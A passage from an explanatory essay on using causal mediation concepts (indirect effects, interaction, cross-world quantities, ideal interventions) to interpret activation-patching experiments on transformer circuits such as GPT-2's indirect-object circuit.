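When we add the PIE to INT, the terms Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′) cancel, leaving Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which is the noising effect. Therefore

NIE = PIE + INT

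TE = PIE + PDE + INT

INT is the change in a component's effect when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Here the head's effect is 2.8 in the corrupted run and 2.1 in the clean run.

Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect (PIE), following a later convention from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The formulas don't cover every kind of ablation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that mean ablation has no PIE or INT because it inserts an activation that no input produces. Zeroing a head on both prompts and comparing the outputs, Y(a, 0) − Y(a′, 0), would give a controlled direct effect instead.

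### AND and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how far noising and denoising can disagree. Suppose a researcher patches component A in a model where A and another component, B, are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The output depends on A and B through an OR gate, an AND gate or a simple average.

| | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: A on, B on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
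| Corrupted: A off, B off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoised: A on, B off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noised: A off, B on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect (PIE) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect (NIE) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction (INT) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With an OR gate, noising A changes nothing because B is still on, so A looks irrelevant, but denoising A alone restores the output. With an AND gate, noising A destroys the output, but denoising A has no effect while B is off. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend noising to find the parts of an AND gate and denoising to find the parts of an OR gate. Real transformers contain rough versions of both, since some heads depend on earlier heads and others perform the same function as each other.

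The scores also can't serve as shares of the behaviour. In the AND gate, noising gives A and B a score of 1 each, although the total effect is only 1.

Diseases can show the same patterns. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts reversible with irreversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but in the paper's simplified account it heals if the reflux stops. The damage therefore matters only while its cause is present, as in an AND gate. Radiation can damage the gonads and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, so the damage is enough by itself and there is no interaction.

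### The recanting witness

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and blood pressure affects both the kidneys and the risk of a stroke. To measure only the effect that reaches strokes through the kidneys, a researcher would need the kidneys to respond to the lowered blood pressure while the rest of the body responded to the original one. Blood pressure is a recanting witness, a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator (here, the kidneys). It would have to take both the value it has with the drug and the value it has without it, which *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) calls a contradiction.

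In 2001 Pearl left open which path-specific effects researchers can estimate from data. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl later answered this for causal graphs without hidden variables. In Pearl's models, researchers can estimate the effect along a set of paths if and only if those paths have no recanting witness (*Graphical models for mediation analysis*, 2018).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that every component of a transformer has a bypass. For example, the residual stream that enters layer 9 feeds head 9.9, but it also reaches later layers by routes around that head, including the other heads in layer 9. When a researcher denoises head 9.9, the stream's influence through the head comes from the clean prompt, while its influence around the head comes from the corrupted prompt.

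This would make the effect impossible to calculate in a study of patients, but in a network the researcher can store both versions of the activity and send each along its own route. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives exactly the path-specific effect through the component with the bypass held at its corrupted values. Because of the residual stream, a component's output always arrives alongside other information and may interact with it.

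### Can an experiment combine two worlds?

Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome under treatment a′ with the mediator at the value it would have had under treatment a. In medicine, this quantity is hard to measure even without a recanting witness. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call it cross-world because no one can receive both treatments at once. They argue that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator can measure it, except in the rare cases where researchers can validly give the same person one treatment and then the other.

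Epidemiologists usually estimate the quantity from different people instead. They combine the mediator values of people on one treatment with the outcomes of people on the other:

average Y(a′, M(a)) = Σ over m of (average Y given a′ and m) × Pr(M = m given a)

This formula normally assumes cross-world independence, which means that Y(a′, m) is statistically independent of M(a). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure this independence.

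*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes how this assumption could fail unnoticed. Suppose knee surgery improves people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. Suppose also that some people carry a gene that slows walking only in natural knees and worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life, only after surgery. Within either the surgery group or the no-surgery group, the gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes, so the usual checks for confounding find nothing. But the formula combines the walking speeds of one group with the outcomes of the other, and the gene affects both.

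Robins and colleagues prefer to replace the cross-world question with one an experiment could answer. Pearl had defended natural effects with examples of useful policies, and they develop one about nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes raises blood pressure, then smoking nicotine-free cigarettes gives the outcome of smoking with the blood pressure of a non-smoker. Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can check the prediction. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) also shows how to express natural effects as interventions, but agrees that real manipulations matching them are rare.

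*Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) describes a crossover design in which researchers find a person's mediator value under one treatment, then switch the treatment while holding the mediator at that value. A patching experiment follows the same steps. Andrews and Didelez explain that with people this design requires a trial "without carryover effects", in which everything returns to its original state before the second treatment. A network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier prompts meets this condition. The researcher can therefore calculate Y(a′, M(a)) for each pair of prompts without assuming cross-world independence, but this does not show whether the effect generalizes to other prompts.

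There is still no obvious prompt edit that corresponds to the nicotine-free cigarette. An edit that changed the output only through head 9.9 would have to leave the rest of the residual stream unchanged, or change it only in ways that don't affect the output. So although the effect is measurable, it may not match anything that happens when people use the model.

### When interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on how the later layers combine their inputs. Suppose they multiply the component's output h by a number r from the bypass. On the corrupted prompt h is 1 and r is 2, and on the clean prompt h is 3 and r is 5.

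- The clean output is 3 × 5 = 15 and the corrupted output is 1 × 2 = 2.
- Denoising gives 3 × 2 = 6, an effect of 6 − 2 = 4.
- Noising gives 1 × 5 = 5, an effect of 15 − 5 = 10.

The interaction is 10 − 4 = 6, which equals the change in h (2) times the change in r (3). If the later layers had added h and r, both effects would have been 2.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream into the logit difference. The streams in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram, and

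INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

where H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is over the same region. INT is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their contributions to the output simply add. The inequality is only an upper limit, so two very different prompts allow a large interaction but don't guarantee one.

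To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures put the heads in the same order. In GPT-2 small the results were:

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the two names swap | 0.919 |
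| Greater-than | the starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three new names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The correlations in the last two rows were even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

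Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. The two indirect-object rows are the best evidence for this because they share a model and task. But the rows differ in more than prompt similarity, since using three new names also removes the repetition that much of the circuit detects.

Interaction is rare in the artificial models that researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer, storing each of the program's variables in its own directions of the residual stream. Each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most contributions add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of prompts. A method that works well on these programs may therefore fail on a trained model.

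### Why a capable head can score low

When the corrupted prompt has three new names, some heads in the indirect-object circuit act almost like gates. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
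| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

The Name Movers behave somewhat like parts of an OR gate. The clean output of head 9.9 strongly favours "Mary" even when patched into a sentence about other people, but replacing it in the clean run lowers the model's performance only slightly. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 behave like parts of an AND gate. Head 5.5 helps detect the repeated name for S-Inhibition Heads such as 8.6, and restoring either one doesn't help when the sentence has no "Mary" to copy.

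The low noising scores of the Name Movers partly reflect self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study that found that later layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference and the model recovers 1.4 when the head is removed, noising gives the head a score of 0.6. A head whose work is completely duplicated by others, a case philosophers call overdetermination, would score zero, however good it is at the task.

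Backup heads are the best-known example, but measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest that they aren't the main reason here. The researchers ablated the three Name Movers together and measured how the effects of other heads changed.

| Head | Noising effect, Name Movers intact | Noising effect, Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
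| 10.7 (Negative Name Mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The biggest change is in head 10.7, which normally contributes against the correct name. Ablating the Name Movers removes their contribution toward "Mary", but it also reduces head 10.7's contribution against "Mary" by about 1.5. The model's output therefore seems to recover partly because of this reduction, and partly because the backup heads contribute more.

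The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers all have negative interactions, but ablating the Name Movers changed the effects of three of them (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) by no more than 0.02. A negative interaction is therefore a poor test of whether a head is a backup for a particular group, because it measures the head's relationship with everything else in the model. This doesn't mean that Wang and colleagues chose the wrong heads, since they used averages instead of activations from another prompt and selected heads by their direct effect on the output.

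### Scores for groups of components

Noising scores for single components need not add up to the score for a group. For two components,

effect of noising A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

In the OR gate, noising either component alone has no effect but noising both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In the AND gate, noising either component alone has an effect of 1, and so does noising both, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These signs are the opposite of those for INT. A positive cross-interaction means each component matters more when the other is noised.

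Larger groups add a term for every pair, every triple and so on. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show how large these terms can be by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with three new names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is about −2.5. The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated.

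These results make more sense if the clean logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. Ablating all the heads would then leave the model with almost no preference between the names, as we might expect when no head supplies information about them. Ablating only the circuit would leave a preference of about 1.2 for the wrong name, "John". Part of the 4.75 fall therefore comes from other heads favouring "John", so the fall doesn't measure how much of the right answer the circuit supplies.

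Cross-interactions also appear outside the indirect-object task. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The two MLPs are evidently partly redundant. Earlier work had described the model's early MLPs as a chain, in which most of them rely on the ones before, but that dependence alone would make MLP 2 matter less once MLP 1 was ablated.

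### Should researchers remove the interaction?

No candidate measure without interaction captures the whole indirect-object circuit. Noising with three new names understates heads whose effects other heads duplicate or oppose. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers rank 4th–12th under denoising but 15th–128th under noising. Denoising leaves out the interaction and recovers these heads, but it misses almost all of the early heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine of these early heads in its top 26, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high, in 19th place.

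Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Swapping the two names nearly eliminates the interaction, and the rankings almost agree. But noising then leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26, because they contribute almost entirely through the interaction that the swap suppresses.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a fully modular description of a component would require explaining and controlling for interactions. The only guaranteed method is to search through combinations of components, which quickly becomes impossible. Even the 26 heads in this circuit form over 67 million subsets. They propose using interaction as a diagnostic instead. A large value indicates that a component's score depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign gives a clue about the relationship.

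They take this view from Ikram and VanderWeele, who argue that interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can describe a real biological process. In one of their examples, all clownfish are born male, and one male in a group becomes female. Reproduction requires both a male and the female, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero. The whole effect is interaction, and an analysis that removed it could not explain how clownfish reproduce.

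The diagnostic view is more convincing than the search for a pure measure, partly because what counts as "pure" depends on which prompt we call clean. If we exchange the labels, noising becomes denoising, and the old natural indirect effect becomes the new pure indirect effect with its sign reversed, while the interaction stays the same. When the two prompts are ordinary sentences with the names swapped, neither is a better baseline. So noising is the right measure of what the model would lose without a head on the clean prompt, rather than a contaminated version of denoising.

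However, the diagnostic doesn't identify which components are responsible. The nine early heads and the two Negative Name Movers all have positive interactions with the model as a whole, but they interact differently with the S-Inhibition Heads. The S-Inhibition Heads have negative cross-interactions with all nine early heads, because they rely on information from those heads. They have positive cross-interactions with both Negative Name Movers, which do less harm when an S-Inhibition Head is missing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart because earlier work had sorted the heads into groups by function, and they warn that interactions may be much harder to interpret in models without such clear groups.

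Averages can also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs was larger than its average size.

Measuring the interaction takes little compute. For each pair of prompts, a researcher needs the clean and corrupted runs, plus one noised and one denoised run per component, or 290 runs for all the heads in GPT-2 small. Testing every pair of heads for cross-interactions would take another 10,296 runs, so it makes sense to start with the heads whose noising and denoising scores disagree most. However, this shortcut can miss cross-interactions. Head 10.2's own interaction is only −0.07, so a researcher would probably skip it, yet ablating head 9.9 alone raises head 10.2's noising effect by 0.15, and ablating all three Name Movers raises it by 0.26.

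## Which explanations a set of patches can tell apart

A set of patches can help decide between two explanations of a model only if the explanations predict different results for at least one patch in the set. Two explanations can agree about every patch to a single head and still disagree about what happens when two heads change together. For example, patching head 10.2 alone, however carefully, would not reveal that its effect grows once the Name Movers are removed.

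### The states an experiment reaches

Kadu and colleagues show how to check which explanations a set of patches can tell apart before looking at any model outputs. They summarise each patched component's output as a single number, such as a for head A and b for head B. A hypothesis is a formula that predicts the logit difference from a and b. The reachable set contains every pair (a, b) that the patches produce.

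Formulas that agree on all of these pairs can still differ anywhere else, so the researcher also has to specify which formulas to consider, such as all polynomials up to degree three. A difference between two of these formulas belongs to the blind space if it is zero on every reachable state. If the difference between two hypotheses lies in the blind space, the experiment can't tell them apart, however many times it is repeated.

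Suppose head A feeds into head B, as an S-Inhibition Head feeds into a Name Mover. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output from the new input. If this relationship is a straight line, the states she reaches all satisfy b = ma + c. When she patches B, A keeps its clean value a₀. Patching one head at a time therefore reaches only two lines, and the product

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both of them. The first factor is zero whenever she patches B, and the second is zero whenever she patches A. She can add any multiple of this product to a hypothesis without changing a single prediction about her data.

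Take a₀ = 1, m = 2 and c = 0, so that B's clean value is 2. One hypothesis is that the logit difference is a + b, and a rival hypothesis is that it is a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a).

| Experiment | a | b | First hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
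| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The hypotheses' predictions differ only in the last two rows. The hypotheses differ on whether B's effect depends on A, which a researcher would want to know. Under the first hypothesis, raising b from 2 to 5 always adds 3. Under the rival hypothesis, it adds 3 when a is 1 and 9 when a is 3.

Holding B at its clean value b₀, which Kadu and colleagues call clamping, separates these two hypotheses. But if the researcher clamps B every time she patches A, she can't detect multiples of (a − a₀)(b − b₀). Neither design is better in general, because each detects differences that the other misses.

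### How much single patches leave open

A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. Along each of the two lines, it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. The lines cross at the clean state, so together they give 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints and leave 3 of the 10 dimensions undetermined. Kadu and colleagues prove that the undetermined share grows with the number of components.

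| Components patched one at a time | Dimensions of the cubic class | Constraints | Share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These percentages count mathematical possibilities, not the probability that an explanation is wrong, since a real network may use none of the unseen terms. Joint patching, which sets several components at once, can cover the whole cubic class if it tries every combination of four values per component, which takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs for five components.

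The figures also assume that one component's output depends linearly on the other's. If the connection between them is a normalisation step, single patches can detect every polynomial below degree five. If it is a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights), they can detect polynomials of any degree, because none is zero along the whole curve.

Real connections are messier than any of these. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. B never lay exactly on a line, so no cubic difference was completely undetectable with single patches, but some were often nearly so. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of the predicted product was more than ten times larger on joint patches than on single ones, so its typical size was at least three times larger. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher for the product than for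 95% of randomly chosen cubic differences, so the line fitted to the data did indicate where single patches were weak.

This is evidence about sensitivity and doesn't show that the models contain such an interaction. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the runs share prompts. They also found that such comparisons are easy to get wrong. When the single patches covered a wider range of values than the joint ones, joint patching seemed to constrain some difference less well in 105 runs. When both covered the same range, this happened in only 9 runs.

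They expected a circuit found with one kind of patch to lose faithfulness when tested with another, but the circuits largely overlapped and did not degrade as they had predicted. They point out that a circuit is only a list of components, whereas the ambiguity they study is about how the components' outputs combine. Single patches may therefore be adequate for finding which heads matter but poor evidence about how those heads work together.

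### Does a Name Mover's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues then tested for an interaction directly, using the S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers of GPT-2 small. Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the S-Inhibition Head's output is u and the Name Mover's is v, with 0 standing for a clean output. The four-point transport contrast is

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The second bracket is the Name Mover's effect as normally measured, and the first is its effect after the other head has changed. T is calculated in the same way as the interaction effect, with a second head in place of the bypass. If T is zero, the Name Mover's effect is the same whether or not the other head has changed. In the invented example above, T is 0 under the first hypothesis and 6 under the other. Ordinary single patches give only the second bracket, so the test needs two extra runs for each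 pair of replacement outputs.

The experiment paired four S-Inhibition Heads with three Name Movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations gave usable data. For each of these, Kadu and colleagues tried 256 pairs of replacement outputs. In the median combination, the typical size of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. T could be larger for individual pairs, and its largest size in each combination had a median of 17.4%. On average, the Name Mover's effect hardly depended on the S-Inhibition Head.

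The S-Inhibition Heads mainly affect where the Name Movers attend, but the test forces the Name Mover's output to a chosen value, so the S-Inhibition Head can't influence that output. The test therefore measures only whether the later layers simply add the two heads' outputs, and they nearly do. This result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the Name Movers, because those came from changing everything else in the model at once instead of one other head.

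Kadu and colleagues repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, after registering two criteria. T had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the "swing", the full range of the Name Mover's effect over all the values tested. All eight templates met both criteria. The first was lenient, since its threshold was more than ten times the earlier result. The second is looser than it sounds, because the swing in the first experiment was usually about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the swing would be about 6.5% of the typical effect.

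A third criterion compared these pairs with controls that used four early heads with no known role in the task. The control contrasts looked much smaller, with a median of 0.0002 logits compared with 0.012, but only 111 of the 268 were clearly larger than the computer's rounding error, and the registered rule required 90%. The comparison is unresolved, so under the registered plan the whole result remains exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8.

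Kadu and colleagues tried to predict T without the extra runs by fitting a cubic polynomial to single patches. The polynomial's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing that T was always zero.

### Many explanations of one small network

In this framework, two algorithms that predict the same outputs count as one hypothesis. Researchers usually also want to know which steps the network carries out and where. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) asked whether the standard tests give a unique answer. They used networks small enough to check almost every possibility.

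Their main example is XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "x or y, but not both". Another is "x without y, or y without x". These algorithms differ in their intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, "x or y" and "both" are true, but "x without y" and "y without x" are false. In principle, a researcher who could find the intermediate steps could tell which algorithm a network used.

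Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when patched. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

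As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

It's hard to know how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A circuit also passed if its final answers were right, regardless of its intermediate steps. Networks that learned several gates had fewer readings, which suggests that harder tasks rule out more explanations. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem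 to disappear at scale to show why it would.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict or control a network might find several explanations equally useful, provided they agree about the cases the engineer cares about. The two hypotheses about heads A and B make the same predictions when only one head is patched, but different predictions when both are.

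*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying what that algorithm is. Sun and Toneva first create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether the two models' internal representations are about as similar to each other as to those of the variants. On 600 small models built from six known algorithms, the method separated those that sort a list from those that count its elements. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The method still requires the circuit to be identified first, so the problem of choosing between 85 circuits remains.

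### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search only rotates a network's activations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

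1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network already performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. By the second assumption, each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can depend on which two prompts a patch combines and what the algorithm would answer. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give that answer, and we can choose the map so that the patch produces that activation, in which case the map computes the whole algorithm.

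The experimental results extend to models that the theorem doesn't cover. With flexible maps, patches matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task 100% of the time in Pythia models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. Two small trained models that had failed to learn the task could also be aligned with the algorithm.

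There are several good replies. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and the paper compares it to extreme overfitting. A map that acts as a lookup table for known inputs may not work on new ones. In practice, the learned maps did work on new sentences, but they failed when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. Testing on new names is easy and would have revealed this failure.

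Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, as we would hope if the maps were finding something real. But the researchers say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task.

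*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to an old one in philosophy. If a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping links its states to the program's, then almost anything runs almost every program. Philosophers concluded that the mapping needs stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues think the best way to study which conditions are right is to ask which explanations generalise and predict.

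One of their examples shows how much depends on the choice of variables. A circuit receives four bits. B₁ records whether the first two match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. We can also describe this circuit with D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. Now D₂ alone determines the output, and D₁ has no effect on it. Changing D₁ while keeping D₂ fixed means flipping both B₁ and B₂, which leaves the output unchanged. Both descriptions give the same predictions about the circuit but differ in what counts as changing one variable, and no experiment on the circuit can settle that without some further reason to prefer one set of variables.

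Requiring linear maps doesn't remove every spurious match. *Parasite Features* gives a hypothetical example in which a neuron added to a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No later layer reads the neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are", and a linear map can combine the two into one direction. Patching along it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" can then change "is" to "are", as if the verb depended on gender. The model uses the verb direction all the time, unlike a dormant pathway. The combined feature can still be recognised as spurious, because no ordinary sentence about a woman makes the model write "are" because the subject is female.

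### Stating the assumptions

A researcher who patches a head doesn't need any assumptions to know what happened in that run. She does need them to conclude that the head is part of a particular mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions, as papers in econometrics do. For activation patching they list three:

- the proposed circuit includes every causal route to the behaviour;
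- the patch doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant;
- the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, captures the behaviour of interest.

Kadu and colleagues' work suggests a fourth, that an effect measured alone carries over when other components change.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, with one coder searching the main text of each. None of the papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more partly did so. The other two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were about how such scores can mislead.

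Two coders then assessed 30 papers. Again they recorded no dedicated section on assumptions, and they counted between 19 and 26 papers that gave a score in place of an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements. This second audit is much weaker than it looks, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as a partial disclosure (their kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the original ten papers deliberately, so those can't show how common the problem is either. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because a reader who knows that a circuit claim assumes no dormant routes knows what to test.

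Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they support it. They also want authors to number their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. They accept that sections listing assumptions this way could become boilerplate.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Even with the assumptions stated, a score from a few hundred patches is only an estimate. In Asiaee's method, the researcher first specifies which prompts and interventions the claim covers and how to score each run from 0 to 1. The method then gives a range for the average score across all of those prompts and interventions, with, say, 95% confidence.

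Researchers look at results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are wider but remain valid however often someone looks. With 2,000 runs fixed in advance, the simplest 95% interval extends about 0.03 either side of the estimate, and allowing for constant checking widens this to 0.07. A more sophisticated version gives narrower intervals when scores vary little, and in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small it reduced the margin to about 0.005. The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, because the method reweights the results so that the average still describes the original population.

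Asiaee applied this to five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task. The score was recovery after denoising the circuit's heads, capped at 1. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. With the sharper method, 102 to 118 runs were enough to certify that each circuit recovered at least 90% on average.

So all five circuits received the certificate, including one with only the three Name Movers, although they are different explanations of how the model does the task. Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. More runs would narrow the margin around each circuit's score, but to find out whether the other ten heads belong in the explanation, a researcher would need patches on which the circuits predict different results.

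## Whether interventions on internal states explain behaviour

A circuit can recover 90% of a behaviour, with a statistical guarantee, without explaining why the model outputs "Mary". Many philosophers think causes explain outcomes because changing the cause would change the outcome. On this view, patching seems well suited to finding explanations, since it changes one internal state and leaves the rest of the program alone. But a patch that changes a vector exactly as intended can still be a poor intervention on the concept the vector is supposed to encode.

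### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward gives the most influential version of this view in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. He treats an explanation as an answer to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in suitable circumstances.

Changing X doesn't always show what X causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In one, an experimenter sets a barometer's needle by hand, choosing its position based on the air pressure. The needle's position will then predict storms, although it doesn't cause them. In the other, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect of receiving treatment.

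Woodward rules these out by requiring an ideal intervention. As Dong sets out the conditions, an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y must:

1. override X's usual causes, so that they no longer affect X;
2. affect Y only through X, which the useless drug fails to do;
3. be statistically independent of anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X, which the barometer experimenter fails to do.

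A claim about an intervention also has to hold for every intervention that fits its description. Suppose Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and X is 1.5 now. On some theories of counterfactuals, "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true because the actual situation is the closest one that fits. On Woodward's account it is false because other values between 1 and 3 would give a different Y. By this standard, "if we removed head 9.9, the model would still answer Mary" is true only if the model answers "Mary" under every replacement that counts as removal.

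### How a patch measures up

A patch easily meets the condition about overriding other causes, since it replaces whatever the earlier layers computed. Methods that add a vector to an activation do not, because the earlier layers still help determine the total. Statisticians call this a soft intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to an experiment that adds random amounts to people's existing income. Soft interventions can still reveal causes if the added amount is unrelated to the existing one.

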